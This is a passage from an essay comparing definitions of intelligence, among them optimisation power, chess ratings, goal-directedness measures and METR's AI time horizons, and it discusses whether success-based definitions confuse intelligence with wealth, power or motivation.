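| Predicting and benefiting (Chen) | Luck | Yes, from forecasts | If it predicts many kinds of event | Prediction and correction of errors |
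| Creating explanations (Deutsch, Thomas) | Copied or built-in knowledge | Yes, from other conjectures | Yes, in theory without limit | Conjecture and criticism |
| g as a cause | Luck, narrow skills | Yes, from other tests | Yes | One cause, which nobody has identified |
| IQ as an index | Luck, narrow skills | Yes, from earlier tests | On average | Many causes, in different mixtures |
| Evaluative label (Ryle, Crane, Curry) | Luck | Yes, from other performances | Among tasks the judge values | None needed |

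Optimisation power is worst at explaining success when we have only one result. The probability of winning four even battles is 1/16, so a general who wins all four scores 4 bits whether he was brilliant or lucky. Saying that he won because he exerted 4 bits of optimisation power only repeats that he won four even battles.

Universal intelligence has the same defect if the score includes the success we want to explain, but leaving that success out can fix it. In the earlier toy case, agent A excelled in the first of three environments. Without that environment, A scores 0.025 on the first machine and B scores 0.094, so we would expect B to do better in the excluded environment. By this measure, A's success there does not result from general intelligence, which is the right answer because A is a specialist.

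Chollet's definition meets the conditions more easily, because a tester can measure how efficiently a system learns some games and use the result to explain why it learned another one quickly. This explanation could be false, for instance if a programmer had built in the rules of that other game. Wang, Deutsch and Thomas say more about the basis, but how well a system adapts or criticises its own ideas is harder to measure separately from its successes.

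Curry (2021), in *g as bridge model*, argues that g is a crude model both of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence and of the brain mechanisms behind it. It leaves out the kinds of everyday intelligence that those mechanisms don't produce, and the features of the mechanisms that don't affect the relevant everyday kind. But he thinks it is a good model of the relationship between the two. If so, g could help researchers find out which mechanisms matter without being one of them.

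The student who solved nine unfamiliar problems had a high index score, which gives her teacher a reason to doubt that she was merely lucky but doesn't explain how she solved them. The school psychologist tested her last spring, before she saw the problems, and students with high averages on twenty varied tests tend to do well on other kinds of problem too.

Even Ryle's label meets most of the conditions. He described a drunken chess player who happens to make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators would attribute it to luck if most of his moves in that state were bad or illegal and he couldn't repeat or explain this one. They would have to look at how he plays the rest of the time before calling the move clever.

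## What each kind of definition lets an observer predict

Spectators who have watched a chess player for long enough can often predict that she will win without knowing what her next move will be. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, illustrates this with an imagined game between Kasparov and Mr G, an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he could only guess the best move he can find, and he would guess the same move for both men. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he can predict that their games will mostly end in wins for Kasparov, and he can check that prediction.

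People often predict the end of a process by working forward from its beginning, as when an astronomer calculates next year's planetary positions from this year's. Some processes allow a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, and the same rule gives its face at every minute in between. Neither method fits Yudkowsky's other example, in which a friend drives him to the airport by turns he can't predict. He can predict their arrival without knowing where in the city they start, but he does need to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. The last condition depends on both the friend and the city, because a driver who is reliable in Boston may get lost in Rome.

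### Predictable results without a goal

Many mindless processes also have unpredictable steps and a predictable result. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, but in a million tosses the number of heads will almost certainly be between 498,000 and 502,000. That prediction follows from the odds for each toss, unlike the prediction about the airport. A passenger who treated every turn as random would expect to miss the airport. Passengers expect to arrive because they know where the driver wants to go, and so they expect the turns to fit together.

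Interference also affects the two cases differently. If someone glues 10,000 of the coins heads up, the total rises by about 5,000 and the other coins don't compensate, but if the police close a road, the driver takes another. Compensation alone doesn't show much intelligence, since even a thermostat makes up for an open window by running the heating longer. But a candle held near its sensor will fool the thermostat, while a driver may still work out the way despite a false road sign.

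### Chess ratings

Chess players can replace Yudkowsky's rough confidence in Kasparov with a number. Under the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player who leads her opponent by d points has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 200 points this comes to 1 ÷ 1.316, or about 0.76. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between her actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 20, the favourite in this case gains 4.8 points by winning and loses 15.2 by losing. Nothing but results goes into the calculation, so a rating is an intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense.

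A rating nevertheless predicts the results of games that have not been played. Suppose Ruth leads Omar by 200 points and Omar leads Lena by 200. The formula gives Ruth an expected score of 0.91 against Lena, even if the two have never met. This prediction goes beyond the recorded results, so it could be wrong, for instance if Lena plays a style that Ruth handles badly.

But an expected score of 0.76 is compatible with 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or with 52 wins and 48 draws, and it doesn't explain either result. It also doesn't cover a change of rules. In a variant called Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, which makes memorised openings almost useless. If one of two equally rated players relies on her knowledge of openings and the other on calculating ahead, their ratings predict an even match, but someone who knew how each of them plays would bet on the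 second.

Universal intelligence is a single score for an agent's performance across all computable environments. An agent with a high score should do well on average in environments drawn at random with the formula's weights, but the score alone gives little idea of how well the agent will do in any particular one.

### When a system has a goal

All these predictions assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. Kasparov clearly wants to win, but the goals of a cell or a computer program are less obvious. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an engineer could in principle follow every electric current in a chess computer. From the design stance, a programmer reads the computer's code and assumes that the machine works as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, an opponent assumes that the computer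 wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will act accordingly. She expects it to save its queen, even though she knows nothing about its circuits or code. Dennett thought that people are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do.

Sutton's test for whether a system has a goal comes from Dennett, and Matuschak applies it to the thermostat. A resident does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its wiring. So by this test, whether the thermostat has a goal depends on who is observing it.

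In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky offers a stricter standard than "useful". An observer should take the intentional stance only if saying what a system wants, and how powerful it is, shortens the whole description of what happens. Suppose a car could end up at any of 1,000 equally likely places. Recording where one trip ended takes about 10 bits, so recording twenty trips takes about 200. Suppose also that naming the airport takes 10 bits, and stating that the driver wants to go there and always succeeds takes another 30. Mentioning the goal then lengthens the description of one trip to the airport from 10 bits to 40, but shortens the description of twenty such trips from 200 bits to 40. An observer who doesn't know the goal beforehand has to infer it from the first few trips, so only the later trips can test whether he is right.

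Besides a short description, Yudkowsky requires that no better description leaves out the goal. Saying that a coin wants to come up heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. The passenger could likewise say that the car always goes to the airport, but that gives no reason to expect a detour when a road is closed or a taxi when the engine fails. Knowing the driver's goal lets the passenger predict both. This condition also depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people by modelling their brains like the parts of a machine, without considering what they want.

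### Comparing two explanations of a result

Yudkowsky also holds that a highly optimised result is strong evidence of an optimiser. The bits in his measure show how rarely chance would do as well, but a commenter on the post pointed out that this is only half of what an observer needs. The observer has to compare the probability of the actual result if there is an optimiser with its probability if there isn't. Suppose any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts.

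The mistake is easy to make in practice. Suppose a chess website suspects a player of copying his moves from a program that always finds the best one. In a position with 32 legal moves, he plays the second best. A random choice would do at least as well one time in 16, so the move scores 4 bits, but it is evidence against copying because the program would have played the best move. If he plays the best move instead, that is 32 times as likely if he is copying as if he is moving at random. But the alternative the website needs to consider is honest play. If honest players of his strength find the move half the time, it is only twice as likely if he is copying, and the website needs many more moves before it can accuse him.

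MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make this comparison into a measure. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To predict it, they construct a range of imaginary mice that all care about the cheese but differ in competence. Each behaves as randomly as it can while still getting the cheese a given proportion of the time, so the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. They choose the imaginary mouse that predicts the real one best, then calculate how much better it does than a prediction of 50 per cent for each direction. In bits, the answer is

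0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, or 0.69 in their units, and one that ignores it scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark the difference. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the score. The score is zero for any goal the system can't affect.

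They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal square without going over a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for pursuing that goal fell, because more ways of behaving would now reach it, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. When they searched for whatever goal best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent was heading for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if its goal was to reach only those.

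An observer who uses this measure still has to decide where to look for goals. Any system that behaves predictably seems perfectly directed at performing its own actions, so asking how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would be uninformative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the goal the system actually pursues. In addition, the measure describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if their opening moves differ and they then spend their time in different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reading a goal from a neural network's internal workings could avoid these problems, but they think behavioural measures are more practical for now.

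The mouse needs very little intelligence to get the top score in a corridor, so goal-directedness isn't the same as intelligence. But the measure shows how much an observer gains by ascribing a goal, which for the mouse is at most one bit per choice.

### Extrapolating from results

The best-known predictions about AI use a record of results, much as chess ratings do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring a model by its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits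 a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

METR (2026) reported in January that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. Anyone can extend such a trend without a theory of what the models are doing. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was about 24 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated a new model's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities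 (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November is close to that forecast. METR had added new and harder tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but simple extrapolation seems to have been fairly accurate.

The trend line has so far predicted better than a mechanism did. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It attributed the recent speed to companies' spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending made up a sizeable share of all computing costs. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. The slowdown could still come in 2027, and a trend line alone cannot show when the trend will end.

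The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent each time. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3. The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. The 95 per cent interval for the 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on earlier ones.

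It's also unclear what a steady doubling time measures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If this is right, we can say that one model is better than another but not how fast models are improving.

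### Where the extrapolations fail

A time horizon is a poor predictor of which tasks a model will complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an employer has a particular two-hour job in mind, the 50% estimate mostly reflects not knowing which of these groups the job belongs to.

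Time horizons are also a poor guide to performance on work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, though recent models came closer than those of a year before. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

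OpenAI's figures show how large the gap can be. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours rather than a day. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80 per cent success and finds that those extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from how people measure task length. METR's human experts were new to the tasks, so they probably took longer than an employee who knows the project would. A job that takes METR's expert a day might take that employee only a few hours.

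### Scales of demand and ability

A horizon describes a task by one number, whereas *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each question by 18. Each number is a rating of how much the question demands of an ability such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds or knowledge of natural science. The levels in use run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, using written rubrics that explain each level and give examples. Its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

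A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that require no higher level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower this percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. A model's profile of abilities can also explain a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

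To test how well the scales predict, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models. It estimated the chance of a correct answer from a question's 18 demands and how hard the answer is to guess. They scored each statistical model by how often it gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen question the language model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting from average performance, the number Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to report, because it gives every question the same chance.

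On questions from familiar tasks, the demand ratings scored 0.84, the same as a language model trained on the full text of the questions. On tasks left out of training, the demand ratings scored 0.81 and the language model 0.79. On entirely new benchmarks, the demand ratings fell to 0.75 and the alternatives fell much further. The estimated chances also remained fairly accurate, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

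The fall to 0.75 was mostly due to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Prediction scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to gaps in the data, since many combinations of demands never appeared in training and few questions were too hard for the best models. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, already answered 84 per cent correctly. The much stronger models of late 2026 would fail even fewer of the same questions, leaving less data to learn from, so the scales would need harder questions before they could predict much about these models.

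Their explanations are also shallower than the word "ability" suggests. Like a chess rating, an ability of 4.3 is a number researchers calculate from results by a fixed rule. It shows where a model is weak, which an average can't do, but doesn't identify what inside the model causes the weakness. Two of the 18 scales don't describe abilities. One rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The other rates a question's volume, in proportion to the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer it. Ten easy additions in one question take longer than a single addition and offer more chances to make a mistake, but don't require better arithmetic.

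METR's measure of difficulty is therefore very close to a scale that Zhou and colleagues consider extraneous to ability. METR tries to avoid the problem by excluding tasks that anyone could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. But two tasks of equal length can require very different things, which may be why GPT-5 always completed some two-hour tasks and never completed others.

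### When an observer needs a mechanism

METR extends a trend to predict how future models will do on similar tasks, while Zhou and colleagues predict how an existing model will do on different tasks. METR's method needs only results, and Zhou and colleagues' method also needs a good description of the tasks. An observer can predict a lot from an effect-based definition as long as the system, its goal and its surroundings stay roughly as they were when it produced those results.

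The effect of changing the system is harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games didn't show how much worse it would do with software that discarded its reasoning between moves. Someone who knew that the model relied on its earlier reasoning could have predicted that it would do worse, though probably not by how much.

Mechanism-based definitions let an observer predict some of a system's behavior in new situations. Chollet's implies that a quick learner will stay quick when the task changes. Wang's implies that even a system with a flawless record will make mistakes where new cases differ from its past experience. But neither definition describes the process in enough detail for an observer to predict what would happen if someone removed part of the system.

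A varied enough record of performance can sometimes replace knowledge of the mechanism behind it. If our two equally rated players had each played a hundred games of Chess960, their ratings in that variant would predict their results in the next game, without anyone knowing who relied on memorised openings. An observer needs to know the mechanism only to predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried on this system or a similar one. The mechanism can also be much narrower than intelligence. Observers who know that a player relies on memorised openings can predict the effect of shuffling the pieces better than they could from any general theory of how people think.

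The same is true of the student who solved nine unfamiliar problems. Her teacher can predict from her average on last spring's tests that she will do well on Friday. He can't use it to predict how she would do without pencil and paper unless some of those tests were oral. For that, he would do better to check how much of her working she had to write down.

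## Whether achieving goals measures intelligence, or also power and motivation

Working on paper improves a student's results, but we don't usually count the paper as part of her intelligence. Money and political office can improve people's results far more, and a definition of intelligence by what it achieves has to exclude them too. In a 2008 comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson wrote that wealth and power also let people achieve otherwise unlikely goals, and that it wasn't clear what distinguished them from optimisation power. A month earlier, a reader of *Optimization* had pointed out that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man becomes much less intelligent when he loses his limbs.

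Others have since used money to illustrate the objection. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* applies it to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A gift of a billion dollars would greatly increase that ability, but it would not make the recipient more intelligent unless she spent some of it on courses. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* makes the same point with ten billion dollars from Bill Gates.

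In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made the objection about political power rather than money. He had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and they asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

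Stalin's case is less clear-cut than the gift, because authority doesn't bring every goal within reach. *Three Notions of "Power"* contrasts Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774 despite his wealth and authority, with Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer who infected his wife and children with cowpox that same year to protect them from smallpox. Stalin could have a dam built or a person executed, but he couldn't obtain a cure for a disease that no doctor understood. He could still get far more of what he wanted than cleverer people without his office, which is enough to support the objection.

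### Borrowed intelligence

One reply to Hanson was that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence. Someone who buys an iPhone benefits from the engineers who designed it without having to design one herself. Outsourcing describes much of what a billion dollars can do, and it also fits Stalin, whose physicists gave him an atomic bomb in 1949.

The reply explains why wealth and intelligence can have the same results, but it doesn't help an observer tell them apart. An observer who measures only the buyer's results will credit her with the engineers' work. To credit the engineers instead, the observer has to find out how the phone came about. Money also buys things that no one's intelligence produced, such as a seam of coal, and many people obeyed Stalin out of fear.

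Yudkowsky sometimes treats everyone involved in an achievement as a single optimiser. In a comment on *Optimization*, he said he speaks of "optimization processes" partly because building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. On this view, the Soviet Union built the bomb, and Stalin was one part of the Soviet Union. We then don't have to call him a genius, but we still have no measure of his own intelligence.

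### Dividing by resources, and pricing them

Yudkowsky told Hanson that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation. His next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, returned to his earlier idea of dividing the bits by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that had gone into the system beforehand. He had already made a similar point about the man without limbs, who becomes less powerful but must be very intelligent if he can still shape the world as he wants. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* applies the division to Gates's gift.

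The division gives a sensible result for the gift if we count only the money the recipient uses. If she could solve a problem for $5 before the gift, she can still solve it for $5 afterwards, so her measured intelligence stays the same. If we counted all the money she has, the gift would lower her measured intelligence as soon as she received it.

It also removes Stalin from the top, because he used the labour of well over 100 million people. But it would score his rise very high, since he was a cobbler's son who began with almost nothing, and his rule very low, although he was the same man. His post as general secretary of the Communist Party counts as a result when we score his rise, but as a resource when we score his rule.

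As blind search showed, dividing bits by resources gives wrong answers. Even if it didn't, the observer would have to combine resources as different as money, time, memory and loyal officials into one total. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* explains why this is hard. Market prices can be wrong, as Yudkowsky told Hanson, and some resources don't come in interchangeable units. If someone draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, no memory could replace another, so counting them doesn't measure how much she used.

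Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, pointed out a way to value resources inside a single mind. Suppose another minute spent planning a journey would add 3 units of expected utility, and another minute spent checking the weather would add 2. The mind should move time from the weather to the planning until the gains are equal. An extra minute then adds the same expected utility wherever it is spent, so expected utility can serve as a common unit for comparing resources. But these values are right only if the mind already divides its time well, which is part of what the observer wants to find out. They also depend on the mind's goal, which Yudkowsky wants to infer from behaviour rather than assume.

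One commenter traced the difficulty to the concept of a resource. Something is a resource for an agent if it could serve several goals but using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. What counts as a resource therefore depends on what the agent wants. For example, a newspaper editor's private telephone number is valuable to a candidate for office but useless to a hermit. The commenter concluded that it never makes sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goal, since the agent has nothing else to save its resources for.

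That goes a little too far, because an agent can still achieve less of its ultimate goal than it might have. We can detect this by comparing the agent with another that has the same goal and resources. This is the partial ordering that Yudkowsky said he might have to accept, and it handles the gift well, since we can compare two people who both have a billion dollars or two who both have nothing. We can ask whether someone else with Stalin's aims would have done better in his office, but not whether Stalin was more intelligent than a physicist who never held office. The comparison requires no theory of how either agent thinks, though the observer has to know the agents' resources as well as their results.

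### Where the agent ends

A reader of *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* replied that Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't count the billion dollars. The agent π is a rule for choosing actions, while a bank balance is part of the environment μ. The gift moves the recipient into a richer environment, which may raise V, her expected reward there. But Υ, her universal intelligence, stays the same because it covers both environments where she is rich and environments where she is poor. In the reader's view, the objection confuses power, which is achieving many goals in one environment, with doing well in many environments.

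Stalin's political office is also part of the environment. To measure his intelligence, we would have to imagine the same man as a castaway, a bank clerk and a student of physics. He might do well in some of these roles, but his success in one environment is poor evidence that he would do better than everyone else across all of them. A reader of *Optimization* raised a similar puzzle about two identical computers buried on the moon, only one of which has enough energy to get itself out. By the same reasoning, the energy is part of the environment, so the computers are equally intelligent.

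The post's author answered that "a wide range" of environments needn't mean all of them. A billion dollars would have helped someone in any job or country between 1900 and 2020. Knowing when US presidents were born and died would help much less often, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. It also isn't obvious why charisma and physical strength should belong to the environment when thinking, like strength, depends on the body. The reader admitted that the boundary between agent and environment is fuzzy for agents physically part of their world, but thought an algorithm could have social skills and couldn't have muscles.

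This reply works best for software, where programmers usually decide what counts as the agent. Even there the choice can matter, as when GPT-6.2 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with its earlier reasoning preserved. For a person, someone has to decide that her brain is part of π and her legs aren't. The natural reason, that she thinks with her brain, is already a modest claim about mechanism. Once we draw the boundary, the formula still doesn't specify how π chooses its actions.

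The AI researcher Richard Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He meant this as a more accessible version of Legg and Hutter's definition. Their agent only sends instructions to a body, so he added "cognitive" to keep readers from concluding that a physically stronger agent is more intelligent. Under this definition, the billion dollars makes no difference, provided the tester forbids the recipient to hire a mathematician. Stalin would have to do the tasks without his staff. He might still do well at some of them, because remembering who owes whom a favour and anticipating a rival's next move are also cognitive tasks.

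If a cognitive task is one that people do by thinking, Ngo's definition refers to a process and is not based purely on effects. A tester could use a fixed list of tasks instead, but would need a reason to include chess and leave out weightlifting. Ngo has said it would be better to define intelligence by cognitive processes such as planning and abstraction. He thought a behavioural definition had been a good start when people were more reluctant to talk about AGI.

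McCarthy's definition, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, excludes power more directly. Money and armies don't compute, so the definition counts only what Stalin achieved through his own memory, judgement and planning. However, "part" suggests a measurable share. Suppose success is judgement multiplied by means, and someone with a judgement of 2 and means of 3 achieves 6. Doubling either would double the result, so no particular share of the 6 comes from her judgement. The billion dollars is also a problem if the recipient is an AI, because it could buy more computers to run on and so increase the computational part of its ability, which McCarthy wanted to keep in the definition.

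McCarthy was also interested in what that part consists of. In a short note, *Defining intelligence* (1983), he wrote that a definition wasn't very fruitful for AI, which has to identify many separate mechanisms, such as tree search, pattern matching and learning from experience. He still tried to define intelligence, describing an intelligent entity as good at "understanding" its situation and at deciding what to do, given its goals. He added that successful action may demonstrate understanding but "isn't identical with it". So McCarthy excludes power by giving up a definition based purely on effects, since an observer has to know which parts of a system compute.

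*"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* suggests another distinction based on process. Intelligence helps an agent both choose plans that fit its values and carry them out, whereas wealth and charisma mostly help it carry them out. Receiving a billion dollars doesn't in itself make someone better at deciding how to use it, although she can pay for advice. In June 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade. His power didn't correct this mistake, and made it far more damaging.

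### How much intelligence contributes to power

Patel considers defining intelligence more narrowly, as something like manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. But he notes that the most powerful people aren't the best at this, and physicists don't run the world. He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this ability than with height, though he gives no figures. He thinks people mostly become powerful by having the authority and trust to get many others to work with them. Games such as Go and Diplomacy give a misleading picture of power because they isolate strategic reasoning.

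As his main evidence, Patel cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, but a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. He attributes the difference to spillovers, because people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more, and can build things like semiconductors together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it acquire an empire.

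The correlation between countries' average IQs and incomes is weaker evidence for spillovers than it seems. Suppose a person's income depends on IQ and independent luck, and the effect of luck has three times the standard deviation of the effect of IQ. The correlation between individual IQ and income is then 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32. In a country of millions, individual luck averages out. If countries differ in average IQ, the national correlation will be close to 1, even though nobody's intelligence has helped anyone else. A better test is whether each extra IQ point goes with a larger rise in income for countries than for individuals. Even then, prosperity might be raising the scores, since rich countries can afford more schooling.

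One of Patel's readers replied that intelligence can be a strong input to power without being the only one. The reader said that charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter, but doubted that someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. A simple calculation shows how this could work. If power depends equally on intelligence and three other traits, all independent, then intelligence and power correlate at 0.5. The most powerful person in a million will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in power, but only about 2.4 in intelligence. Roughly 8,000 of the million will be more intelligent than that, so even if intelligence matters a great deal, we should not expect the most powerful person to be close to the most intelligent.

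This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence has little to do with power, but the definition still fails. If intelligence is one of four inputs to power, anyone who measures intelligence by power is also measuring the other three.

A commenter on a forum that reposted Patel's essay gives another reply, arguing that thinkers and leaders are different people only because of human limits. A brilliant physicist may be an idiot about social matters, while a politician may not know what physics makes possible. An AI could understand both and run as thousands of cooperating copies. The commenter accepts that power comes from coordination but assumes that the copies would coordinate more easily than people do. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

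By November, Patel was suggesting measures of AI progress that leave power out. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) mentions how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how soon an AI that has seen only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Wealth and political power would not help a player who has to learn the game herself.

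Another drawback of defining intelligence by success is that it rules out the possibility that more intelligence could be a disadvantage overall. In an exchange with Ngo, a critic preferred to leave that question to the evidence, and imagined an agent that others trust more because it can prove it isn't very clever. One of Patel's readers suspected that a higher IQ would make some politicians less effective, because pausing to think looks weak on television. They may be wrong, but under a definition by success, an ability that made agents do worse in most environments wouldn't count as intelligence.

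### Able but unwilling

A lack of motivation can make an able person look unintelligent. A child who doesn't care about a puzzle may leave it unsolved although she could easily solve it. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the rewards, so a child who ignores them scores low. Treating her body and possessions as part of the environment doesn't fix this, because her indifference affects which actions she chooses, and π describes how the agent chooses actions.

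Yudkowsky's measure uses the agent's own preferences, but it has the same difficulty. If the child is indifferent between solving the puzzle and leaving it, every outcome is at least as good to her as the one she gets, so the probability of doing at least that well is 1 and she scores 0 bits however able she is. Ambitious people have an advantage for the same reason. Someone who wants only a quiet life might well have got one by chance, but few of the ways Stalin's life could have gone would have given him the power he wanted.

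One remedy is to compare what an agent does with what it could do if it tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with language models. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result).

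A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Everitt and his new co-authors criticise an earlier measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which he also worked on, for ignoring differences in ability. By that measure, a mouse that often misses the cheese gets a low score whether it has a poor sense of smell or isn't hungry.

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The models could measure a block any number of times, with a typical error of 10 per cent each time. Averaging nine measurements of a 9 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.9 cm to 0.3 cm. The four main tasks combined skills that Everitt and colleagues also tested separately.

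| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose the arrangement and also build it | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
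| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights at the start | All five skills |

To make building harder, they gave each action a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

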